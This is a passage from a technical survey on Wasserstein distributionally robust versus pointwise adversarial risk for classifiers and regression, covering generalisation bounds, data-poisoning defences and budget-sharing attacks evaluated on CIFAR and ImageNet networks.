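The optimal risk in the example also converges to its pointwise value, 1/4, because the classifier can avoid the critical radius. Moving the boundary from 1/4 to $1/4+\delta$ puts class 1 more than $\varepsilon$ from the error region, so its worst-case error rate tends to zero as $p$ grows. The risk of the shifted rule tends to $1/4+\delta/2$, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small.

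### Linear regression with one budget per sample

Squared loss behaves differently, because it rises smoothly and without limit. Let $\beta$ be the weight vector of a linear predictor and $r_i=y_i-x_i\cdot\beta$ the residuals on $n$ samples. An attacker who moves $x_i$ by a distance $t_i$ can raise $|r_i|$ by at most $t_i\|\beta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. In the result of Stefansson and colleagues mentioned at the start, which gives each sample its own allowance, the worst risk over the $W_p$ ball around the sample for $2\le p\le\infty$ is

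$$\sup\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\;:\;t_i\ge0,\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The Wasserstein ball is centered at the joint distribution, and changing the response has infinite cost. No sample's mass has to be split. Earlier work had proved only that the expression is a lower bound in general, or that equality holds in special cases.

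To see why splitting doesn't help, write the loss on one sample in terms of the amount $u=t^p$ that the attacker spends on it:

$$\big(|r|+u^{1/p}\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2|r|\,\|\beta\|_*\,u^{1/p}+\|\beta\|_*^2\,u^{2/p}.$$

For $p\ge2$, both powers of $u$ are at most 1, so the loss is concave in $u$. Moving part of a sample's mass far and leaving the rest in place therefore produces a smaller loss than moving all of it by one common distance. With the 0-1 loss, however, splitting a sample can produce a larger loss, as in the greedy attack.

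For $p<2$, the last term grows faster than $u$. Moving a share $m$ of the mass a long distance $L$ uses $mL^p$ of the budget $\varepsilon^p$ and adds about $mL^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ to the risk. If $mL^p=\varepsilon^p$, the risk increases by about $\varepsilon^pL^{2-p}\|\beta\|_*^2$, which tends to infinity with $L$. The distributional risk is therefore infinite for every nonzero $\beta$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, while the pointwise risk is finite.

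Now take two samples with $|r_1|=0$ and $|r_2|=2$, and let $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$. A pointwise attacker raises both by 1, which gives a risk of $\tfrac12(1^2+3^2)=5$. Under $W_2$, it is best to leave the first sample alone and spend the whole budget on the second. Its residual rises by $\sqrt2$, and the risk is $\tfrac12(2+\sqrt2)^2\approx5.83$. Higher orders spread the budget more evenly:

| Order $p$ | Increase in $\lvert r_1\rvert$ | Increase in $\lvert r_2\rvert$ | Risk |
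|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| $\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Here the risk does tend to the pointwise value, as Stefansson and colleagues show in general. (Their displayed formula for the limit omits the factor $1/n$.)

For nonzero $\beta$, a positive budget and any finite $p\ge2$, the two risks agree exactly when all the residuals have the same size. If they do, an even allocation is optimal, because $p\ge2$ keeps both the mean of the $t_i$ and the mean of their squares within the pointwise limits. If they don't, the attacker gains by shifting a little of the allowance from a sample with a small residual to one with a larger residual. By the formulas given earlier for $p=2$, the gap is then

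$$2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}-\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Bigg),$$

which is large when a few residuals are much larger than the rest. A data set with outliers can therefore have very different risks under the two models.

### Small budgets and smooth losses

Equal residuals are a special case of a condition on the gradient of the loss. To first order, moving an input $x$ by a small distance $t(x)$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by $t(x)\,\|\nabla\phi(x)\|_*$. A pointwise attacker sets $t(x)=\varepsilon$ everywhere and gains $\varepsilon$ times the mean size of the gradient. A distributional attacker has to satisfy only $\mathbb E[t(x)^p]\le\varepsilon^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the best choice makes $t(x)$ proportional to $\|\nabla\phi(x)\|_*^{q-1}$, where $q=p/(p-1)$, so that inputs where the loss is steeper move further. The risk is then

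$$\mathbb E[\phi]+\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla\phi\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon).$$

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved this expansion for $1<p<\infty$, assuming a continuous gradient that grows no faster than $|x|^{p-1}$. Their theorem also covers problems in which a decision-maker minimises the worst-case loss. It shows that re-optimising the decision for the attack gives no first-order gain over keeping a solution that was optimal without one, or the least sensitive such solution if there are several. Bai and colleagues adapted the expansion to classifiers under label-preserving attacks and included $p=\infty$. In that case $q=1$, and the formula gives the mean gradient size, as it should for a pointwise attacker.

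To first order, the gap between the risks is therefore

$$\varepsilon\Big[\Big(\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla\phi\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}-\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla\phi\|_*\big]\Big].$$

The first-order term of the gap is zero exactly when the gradient has the same size at almost every input. In the regression example with $\|\beta\|_*=1$, the gradient sizes are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a root mean square of 2.83. The exact risks are $2+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ for the pointwise attacker and $2+2.83\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ for $W_2$, so the first-order term accounts for the whole gap at every budget.

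The first-order formulas for the two risks generally have an error term. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017), Gao, Chen and Kleywegt proved a lower bound on the distributional risk at a fixed radius. If $p\ge2$ and the gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, the risk falls short of the first-order formula by at most $h\varepsilon^2$. A Taylor expansion reduces this error to $h\varepsilon^2/2$, gives an upper bound with the same error, and applies equally to the pointwise risk. The gap between the two risks therefore differs from its first-order value by at most $h\varepsilon^2$. If the gradient has the same size at every data point, the two risks are within $h\varepsilon^2$ of each other.

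The next term in the expansion shows how curvature enters. Bartl and colleagues had an upper bound for it, and Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, found its exact value. For inputs on the real line, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\phi''(x)\,T(x)^2\big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the first-order optimal move divided by $\varepsilon$. For a pointwise attacker, $T(x)^2=1$ wherever the slope is nonzero. The distributional attacker gives more weight to the curvature at inputs where the loss is steep.

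Sauldubois's assumptions include that no single point has positive probability, and the main example is a strongly concave loss. The slope of such a loss can't have the same size at almost every input, so here the second-order term gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the two risks but doesn't add a new case where they agree.

### Losses with bounded slope

For Lipschitz losses, which change by at most $L$ per unit of distance moved, the bound that Liu and colleagues gave for the pointwise risk also holds for the distributional risk at any $p\ge1$. By Jensen's inequality, a $W_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ limits the average distance to $\varepsilon$ as well. Therefore

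$$\mathbb E[\phi]\le R_\varepsilon\le\widehat R^{\,p}_\varepsilon\le\mathbb E[\phi]+L\varepsilon,$$

and the gap is at most $L\varepsilon$. The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, so the bound doesn't apply to error rates, for which the gap can be far larger than the budget.

If the pointwise attacker achieves the full increase of $L\varepsilon$, a distributional attacker can't do better, and the two risks agree at every order. This happens for an affine loss $\phi(x)=c+v\cdot x$ on the whole space, where every input can gain exactly $\varepsilon\|v\|_*$. It also happens for a linear classifier with hinge loss if every example has a margin $yf(x)\le1$, as in the earlier case where an attack raised each example's loss by 0.3. If some examples have larger margins, the risks differ, because the hinge loss is flat there and a pointwise attacker uses at least part of its allowance on them without raising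 the loss.

At $p=1$, the gap can come close to its maximum. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), Gao connects the $W_1$ risk to the Lipschitz constant of the loss. If the loss attains its steepest slope $L$ arbitrarily far away, the $W_1$ risk is exactly $\mathbb E[\phi]+L\varepsilon$, regardless of the gradients at the data. The attacker moves a tiny share of the mass very far, where the loss rises at nearly the rate $L$. A worst-case distribution may not exist, because moving the mass further can always increase the expected loss slightly.

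Suppose a logistic regression model has a margin of 3 on every example, and let $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=0.25$. The log loss is 0.049 without an attack. A pointwise attacker lowers every margin to 2.75, which raises the loss to 0.062. Under $W_1$, the risk is $0.049+0.25=0.299$, because the log loss has a slope close to 1 in magnitude at very negative margins. The two adversarial risks differ by 0.237, which is close to $L\varepsilon=0.25$.

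Under $W_2$, the risk in this example is again 0.062, the same as the pointwise risk. All the margins are equal, so there is no advantage in allowing one example a larger perturbation than another. Moving a few examples far away doesn't raise the risk either, because the budget used now grows with the square of the distance while the loss grows only linearly. At $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=0.5$, such moves do begin to raise the risk slightly, to 0.0792 under $W_2$ compared with 0.0789 for the pointwise attacker.

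## From the true distribution to a finite sample

In practice a trainer doesn't know the true distribution $P$. The trainer has $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and works with their empirical distribution $P_n$, which gives each of them probability $1/n$. The two adversarial risks are equal for any distribution, including this one:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell((x',y_i),w)\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell((x,y),w)\big],$$

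where changing a label has infinite cost. The left side is what adversarial training tries to minimise. Adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust optimisation over a $W_\infty$ ball centred on the sample, apart from the error that comes from searching for the worst replacements by gradient steps.

The measurability problem that Pydi and Jog raised does not arise under $P_n$. The expected worst-case loss is an average of its values at the $n$ data points, so its behavior elsewhere doesn't matter. An attack is a list of $n$ replacements, and choosing them requires no selection theorem. Every distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball splits into $n$ pieces of mass $1/n$, one in the $\varepsilon$-ball around each $x_i$, so the earlier argument applies to each piece.

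Operations researchers use the same equivalence. Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt (2019), in *Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization*, study decisions made in two stages, such as stocking warehouses before demand is known and shipping goods afterwards. They average the cost over past data while an adversary perturbs each data point within a ball. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) starts from the same formulation. Both papers keep the perturbed points inside a set known to contain all possible values. Without this restriction, an adversary could turn a zero transport capacity into a negative one, and no shipping plan would be feasible. For images, the same restriction keeps pixel values in their range. The equality still holds when each point can move only within the part of its ball that lies inside the set.

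### The ball may miss the true distribution

To guarantee that a low worst-case loss around the sample carries over to the population, the ball must be large enough to contain $P$ with high probability.

If $P$ has unbounded support, no $W_\infty$ ball of finite radius around $P_n$ contains $P$. Any transport plan from $P$ to $P_n$ must move all the mass to the $n$ sample points, and some of that mass starts arbitrarily far from all of them, so $W_\infty(P,P_n)=\infty$. This holds for a Gaussian at every sample size.

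Bounded support doesn't guarantee that $W_\infty(P,P_n)$ shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the inputs of a class are at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Unless the sample splits evenly between the two points, some mass has to move the whole distance, and $W_\infty(P,P_n)=1$. An even split occurs in about 8% of samples of 100 but only 0.8% of samples of 10,000, so more data makes coverage less likely at any radius below 1. The $W_1$ distance does shrink, because it is the absolute difference between the observed share at either point and one half, which averages about 0.04 for 100 inputs and 0.004 for 10,000.

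The $W_\infty$ distance does shrink as the sample grows if the distribution has no such gaps. For inputs uniform on $[0,1]$, it equals the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the true and the empirical distribution functions. A ball of radius about 0.13 around the empirical distribution contains the true distribution in 95% of samples of 100 points, and a radius of 0.014 is enough for samples of 10,000.

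For finite $p$, the distance between $P_n$ and $P$ tends to zero whenever $P$ has a finite $p$-th moment, even if its support is unbounded, but it can shrink very slowly. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) use a bound on the expected $W_1$ distance that falls like $n^{-1/d}$ for inputs in $d\ge3$ dimensions, assuming a finite third moment and a cost of 1 for changing a label. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as much data. The two drawbacks explained earlier also remain. The guarantee on pointwise risk may be loose, and if changing a label has infinite cost, the ball contains $P$ only when the label proportions in the sample match those in $P$.

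### Generalisation without coverage

A classifier can do well on new attacked data even if the ball around the sample does not contain $P$. For a classifier chosen before seeing the data, the pointwise risk on the sample is an average of $n$ independent values of the worst-case loss, so the law of large numbers applies. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of 10,000 values is within 0.014 of the population risk with probability at least 95%, even if the inputs are Gaussian. By the equality of the two adversarial risks, this average also estimates the worst expected loss over the $W_\infty$ ball around $P$.

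Training chooses the classifier after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all candidate classifiers at once. Birrell and Shen (2026) derive such a bound from covering numbers in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every loss function in the class is within a given distance of one of them. If two loss functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their suprema over any ball also differ by at most $\delta$. The attack therefore doesn't increase the covering number, and the bound doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

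Suppose the classifier has $k$ parameters in a unit ball, and the loss lies between 0 and $b$, is Lipschitz in the input, and changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameters. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the adversarial risk on the sample. With probability at least $1-\exp(-nt^2/2b^2)$, Birrell and Shen show that

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\inf_\theta R_\varepsilon(\theta)+96\sqrt{\frac{2Lbk}{n}}+t .$$

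The rate $n^{-1/2}$ doesn't depend on the input dimension, but the constants are large. With $L=b=1$ and 100 parameters, the square-root term exceeds 1 at a million examples, which makes the bound trivial. The term falls to 0.1 only at about 184 million examples.

Their theorem also covers soft caps, which let an input leave the $\varepsilon$-ball but add a penalty. If the penalty grows like the $q$-th power of the excess distance, the dual variable $\lambda$ adds about as much complexity as $q$ extra parameters. Earlier bounds for fixed $W_p$ balls were worse when the ball's size $r$ was small, and one had an error term proportional to $r^{-(p-1)}$. Birrell and Shen prove similar guarantees for attackers who can also reweight the examples, but only for classification.

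Tu and colleagues took a less direct route in 2018, bounding the pointwise risk by the $W_1$ risk and then using duality. They assume a bounded space of examples and bounded, upper semicontinuous losses. They also need a weak Lipschitz condition: for each example, some price $\lambda$ per unit of distance must be high enough that no move raises the loss by more than it costs. Let $\lambda^+$ be the lowest price that works for the whole sample. Setting $\lambda=\lambda^+$ in the dual formula gives

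$$\text{W}_1\text{ risk on the sample}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell((x_i,y_i),w)+\lambda^+\varepsilon .$$

The bound on the population risk adds terms for sampling error, which depend on covering numbers. It reduces to an ordinary generalisation bound when the budget $\varepsilon$ is zero, whereas an earlier bound by Lee and Raginsky tends to infinity as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

Going through $W_1$ can lose a lot of precision. In the earlier logistic regression example, where every margin was 3, the pointwise risk was 0.062, but the two terms above come to almost 0.3 if the input space is large, even when label changes are impossible. Tu and colleagues allow label changes at a finite cost, which can raise $\lambda^+$ further.

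### Rates for neural networks

These bounds compare a classifier with the best in its own class. Liu and colleagues instead compare a neural network with the predictor that has the lowest adversarial risk among functions on $[0,1]^d with smoothness $\alpha\ge1$, so they also count the error from approximating that predictor with a network. Here $\alpha$ is roughly the number of bounded derivatives and may be fractional. Their estimator minimises the adversarial risk on the sample over ReLU networks, whose units output $\max(0,u)$ for an input $u$. A constraint on the weights keeps each network's Lipschitz constant below $K$.

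Raising $K$ improves the approximation but requires larger networks, which increases the sampling error. Liu and colleagues let $K$ grow like $n^{(d+1)/(2d+3\alpha)}$ to balance the two. For losses that are Lipschitz in the prediction, the adversarial excess risk is then at most of order

$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}+\varepsilon\,n^{-(d+3\alpha-1)/(2d+3\alpha)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Since the inputs lie in a unit cube, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 and the second term never dominates. A fixed budget therefore doesn't slow the rate.

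For squared loss, they prove the faster rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2d+5\alpha)}$, but the attack now adds a term of order $\varepsilon\,n^{(d+1)/(2d+5\alpha)}$, which grows with the sample. The faster rate holds only if the budget shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(d+2\alpha+1)/(2d+5\alpha)}$. With ten inputs and $\alpha=2$, that means $\varepsilon$ must fall like $n^{-1/2}$. The table shows how much data it takes to halve each bound in this case, ignoring logarithms:

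| Setting, with $d=10$ and $\alpha=2$ | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz loss, fixed budget | $n^{-1/13}$ | 8,192 times as much |
| Squared loss, shrinking budget | $n^{-2/15}$ | 181 times as much |
| Squared loss, no attack, best possible rate | $n^{-2/7}$ | 11 times as much |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At $\alpha=2$, halving the bound for Lipschitz losses would take $2^{3075}$ times as much data, so the rate can't explain how adversarial training performs on images.

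Liu and colleagues also bound the same estimator's excess risk under other criteria. Without an attack, the bound has an extra term of order $\varepsilon$, so for a fixed budget it doesn't tend to zero as the sample grows. They take this to suggest that robustness can hurt accuracy, but note that a full analysis also needs lower bounds. Against a $W_1$ attacker, the extra term is $K\varepsilon$, which grows with the sample because $K$ does. The guarantee for pointwise attacks therefore doesn't extend to distributional attacks of finite order.

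Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, note that the earlier upper bounds came without matching lower bounds. They derive the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate any estimator can guarantee over a class of smooth regression functions. It is the sum of the rate without an attack and a term that depends on the attack size and the smoothness of the function. Below a critical attack size, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the attack doesn't change the rate. A piecewise polynomial estimator attains the minimax rate, and a version that can be used without knowing the attack size or the smoothness loses at most a logarithmic factor.

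Their risk compares the prediction at the attacked input with the true regression function at the original input, so even the true function has a positive risk if it varies within the attacker's reach. Liu and colleagues subtract the lowest achievable adversarial risk, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable at a fixed budget.

### Central limit theorems

A central limit theorem describes the random error of an estimate, which makes confidence intervals possible. For a fixed classifier, the ordinary theorem is enough. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the classifier with its boundary at 0 had an adversarial risk of 0.309, and an estimate of that risk from 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.005.

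The optimal risk is harder, because the best classifier changes with the sample. Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems for it, with soft classifiers and an attacker who pays for distance instead of facing a hard cap. The cost must be strictly convex and grow faster than linearly, as $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$ does for $p>1$. Write $\mathscr R(\mu)$ for the optimal value on the distribution $\mu$, and $\mu^n$ for the empirical distribution. The first theorem is

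$$\sqrt n\,\big(\mathscr R(\mu^n)-\mathbb E[\mathscr R(\mu^n)]\big)\;\to\;N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}_\mu[g(x,y)]\big),$$

where $g$ is the solution of the dual problem. It measures how much the optimal value responds to a little extra probability at $(x,y)$.

This theorem is centred on the average estimate, which may differ from the true optimum $\mathscr R(\mu)$. The second theorem removes this bias by adding the same smooth random noise to the sample and the population, so it describes the optimal risk on noisy data.

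Both theorems require $g$ to be unique, since two solutions could give different variances. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal attack leaves some mass unpaired. If the attack pairs all the mass, adding a constant to $g$ on one class and subtracting it on the other gives another solution, which can have a different variance.

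A hard cap falls outside their theorems because the optimal risk can jump. In their example, three equally likely classes are at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The attacker can move each class a distance of at most 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. All three can therefore be moved to the origin, and the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third class shifts left by any amount, the attacker can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the risk drops to 1/3. This rules out a proof that relies on continuity, but not every central limit theorem for hard caps.

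The convex cost also lets us bound the excess population risk of the classifier that is optimal on the sample, with no restriction on the set of classifiers. This excess risk is at most a constant times $W_1(\mu,\mu^n)$, where changing a label costs 1. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks at the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$.

### When someone has shifted the training data

So far the training examples have come from the true distribution, but the data poisoning attacks that Tao and colleagues study perturb them. Adversarial training on the perturbed data is a defence because it minimises an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data.

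Let $D$ be the clean distribution and $\widehat D$ the perturbed one, with $W_\infty(D,\widehat D)\le\varepsilon$. Write $R_\varepsilon(f,D)$ for the pointwise risk of $f$ on $D$, which is the ordinary risk when $\varepsilon=0$. Then

$$R_0(f,D)\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(f,\widehat D)\;\le\;R_{2\varepsilon}(f,D).$$

The first inequality is the bound that Tao and colleagues proved. Distance is symmetric, so $D$ lies in the $W_\infty$ ball around $\widehat D$, and the worst risk in that ball is $R_\varepsilon(f,\widehat D)$. The second follows from the triangle inequality, since every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $\widehat D$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of $D$. So if some classifier resists attacks of size $2\varepsilon$ on clean data, and adversarial training on the perturbed data reaches the minimum adversarial risk, the trained classifier has a low ordinary risk on clean data.

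Each perturbed training example is within $\varepsilon$ of its original, so the clean and perturbed empirical distributions are within $\varepsilon$ in $W_\infty$, even if the inputs have unbounded support. The coverage problem therefore doesn't arise between the two training sets, and the first inequality bounds the error on the clean training examples. Extending the bound to new examples requires a generalisation bound, which Tao and colleagues leave to future work. Capping the average shift at $\varepsilon$ would not be enough, because the poisoner could move 1% of the examples by $100\varepsilon$, much farther than the pointwise adversary used in training can move them.

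Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two Gaussian classes labelled $-1$ and $1$. One strong feature has mean $y$, and many weak features have mean $\eta y$. Take 10,000 weak features, $\eta=0.01$ and unit variances. The best classifier on clean data is right 92% of the time. By moving every weak feature by 0.02, the poisoner reverses its correlation with the label:

| Classifier | Ordinary error on poisoned data | Adversarial risk on poisoned data | Ordinary error on clean data |
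|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary error on poisoned data | 0.079 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| Uses only the strong feature | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.159 |

Ordinary training selects the first classifier, which does no better than guessing on clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 selects the second, because the simulated attacker can erase the weak features.

In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on data perturbed by six attacks. Each attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. L2C, an earlier attack, trains a separate network to generate the perturbations. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images, in percent:

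| Perturbation of the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| L2C | 15.8 | 82.8 |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.7 | 84.2 |
| Each image made easier to classify | 61.4 | 86.7 |
| One pattern per class, pushing towards a wrong class | 9.4 | 86.4 |
| One pattern per class, making the class easier | 13.6 | 83.2 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1 | 84.6 |

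A random pattern for each class, which takes seconds to generate, is enough to ruin standard training, because the network learns the patterns instead of the objects. Training with random noise helped little, with accuracies between 10.5% and 63.4% on the perturbed data sets, where guessing would score 10%. Adversarial training restored accuracy to about the level it reaches on clean data. Standard training scores 9 points higher on clean data, so the defence lowers accuracy if nobody has tampered with the data.

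The bound on the clean risk requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's. In separate experiments where the poisoner had a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the defence worked best with smaller budgets of about 0.4 against the two attacks that optimise one pattern per class, 0.25 against those that perturb each image separately, and 0.1 against random patterns.

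## Attacks and training with a budget shared across inputs

Gradient attacks on images usually allow every image the same maximum perturbation, $\varepsilon$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at each image, takes a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeats this, moving the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original whenever a step goes too far. Under a $W_p$ budget with finite $p$, the attacker must also decide how to divide the budget among the images.

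### Steps that depend on the gradient

In 2023, Bai and colleagues turned the first-order expansion of the distributional risk into an attack. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at image $i$, and let $h(g_i)$ be the direction of length 1 in which the loss rises fastest. With $q=p/(p-1)$, each step is

$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;x_i+\alpha\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}h(g_i),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\|g_j\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

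If the steps take the set of images as a whole outside the Wasserstein ball, a projection brings it back.

Suppose $p=2$ and two images have gradients of size 1 and 3. Then $\Upsilon=\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the images move by $0.45\alpha$ and $1.34\alpha$. The squares of these steps average $\alpha^2$, so together they use the same budget as moving each image by $\alpha$.

At $p=\infty$, we have $q=1$, so the exponent is zero and every image moves by $\alpha$. If distance is measured as the largest change in any pixel value, $h(g_i)$ is the sign of the gradient. A single step is then the fast gradient sign method, and repeated steps are projected gradient descent. Both are standard pointwise attacks.

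A shared budget also affects which loss the attacker should use. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has crossed the decision boundary. This does no harm in a pointwise attack, because an image can't use another's allowance, but in a distributional attack the misclassified image goes on using budget that could cause an error elsewhere. The same is true of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss designed for attacks. If $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the DLR loss is

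$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Bai and colleagues replaced the DLR loss with a rectified version, ReDLR, which equals DLR on correctly classified images and zero on misclassified ones. Once an image is misclassified, its gradient is zero, so the attack stops changing it.

They attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The table gives the average robust accuracy, the percentage of images that the networks still classify correctly under attack. AutoAttack is a standard collection of pointwise attacks.

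| Distance and budget | Pointwise, AutoAttack | $W_2$, cross-entropy | $W_2$, DLR | $W_2$, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 61.7 |

The $W_2$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball, so the true $W_2$ accuracy in the first row can't exceed 57.7%. The 61.3% and 79.0% are above this limit because the attacks used to measure them were weak. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

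Bai and colleagues also estimate a lower bound without running a full attack. Let $V_0$ and $V_\varepsilon$ be the average loss before and under the worst attack, and $W_0$ the average loss on the images that the network gets wrong without an attack. For small budgets, and under assumptions on how the attack changes the two groups of images, the share of the original accuracy that survives is at least about

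$$\frac{W_0-V_\varepsilon}{W_0-V_0}.$$

If $W_0=2$ and the attack raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.8, the network keeps at least about 80% of its original accuracy. With a first-order approximation for $V_\varepsilon$, the calculation takes about 1.5 seconds for 100 images on a large network, compared with 40 minutes for AutoAttack. The resulting estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound at practical budgets, since for pointwise attacks of size 8/255 it was higher than the measured value for some networks.

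### Finding errors first and allocating mass afterwards

The gradient-scaled attack moves each image as a whole, and it can use budget on an image that never reaches the boundary or push another well past it. Le and colleagues avoid both kinds of waste by splitting the attack into two stages.

The first stage searches for a nearby misclassified point for each correctly classified image. It considers the wrong labels with the highest scores (three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100, ten on ImageNet). For each of these labels, the search moves the image in the direction that most increases that label's score relative to the true label's, taking up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$, for a maximum distance of $4\varepsilon$. When a step crosses the decision boundary, the search halves the last interval eight times to locate the crossing. It keeps the closest misclassified point across all the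 labels tried.

The second stage decides how much of each image's probability to send to its candidate points. With $w_{i,z}$ for the mass sent from image $i$ to candidate $z$, it solves the linear program

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i,z}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_z w_{i,z}=\frac1N,\qquad \sum_{i,z}d(x_i,z)^p\,w_{i,z}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

The candidates for each image include the image itself, so the attacker can leave it unchanged. For the 0-1 loss, choosing among the candidates is the knapsack problem from before, with the distances the search found instead of the true distances to the error region. The distances found are never shorter than the true ones, so the resulting error rate is a lower bound on the distributional risk.

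Le and colleagues tested how much the second stage adds on one ResNet-18 for each data set. The table gives accuracy in percent under $W_2$, where distance is the largest pixel change and the budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Data set | Gradient-scaled attack alone | Its points, with mass reallocated | New search, with mass reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
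| CIFAR-100 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 15.3 | 8.3 | 2.7 |

Only part of the improvement in the middle column comes from reallocation. Le and colleagues also ran the gradient-scaled attack with four times the budget to collect more candidates, then used repeated halving to move the errors it found closer to the original images.

At $p=\infty$, images don't share a budget, so the second stage only moves all of each image's mass to the worst candidate within $\varepsilon$. In the available comparisons, this stage changed the accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

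### How far accuracy falls

The same experiments measure the gap between the two risks on real networks. Le and colleagues evaluated 18 RobustBench networks on all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, again measuring distance by the largest pixel change. For $W_2$, the table gives accuracy under their two-stage attack. For $W_\infty$, it gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the three ResNet-18 networks and under the minimum-margin attack, a faster pointwise method, for the others.

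| Data set and budget | Network | No attack | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.8 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2 | 67.8 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Mean of four networks | 71.8 | 37.3 | 9.1 |
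| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Mean of four networks | 69.0 | 45.2 | 17.7 |

Sharing the budget across inputs lowers the measured accuracy by a further 23 to 33 percentage points for every network except the one with ordinary training, whose accuracy is already about zero. Under $W_1$ the accuracy is lower still, at 28.5% for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

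The $W_2$ attacker doesn't need very large perturbations to achieve this. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the attack changes the classification of 51% of the images from right to wrong. Even if it uses the whole budget on those images, it moves them a root-mean-square distance of only $8/\sqrt{0.51}\approx11$ in units of 1/255, compared with the pointwise attacker's limit of 8.

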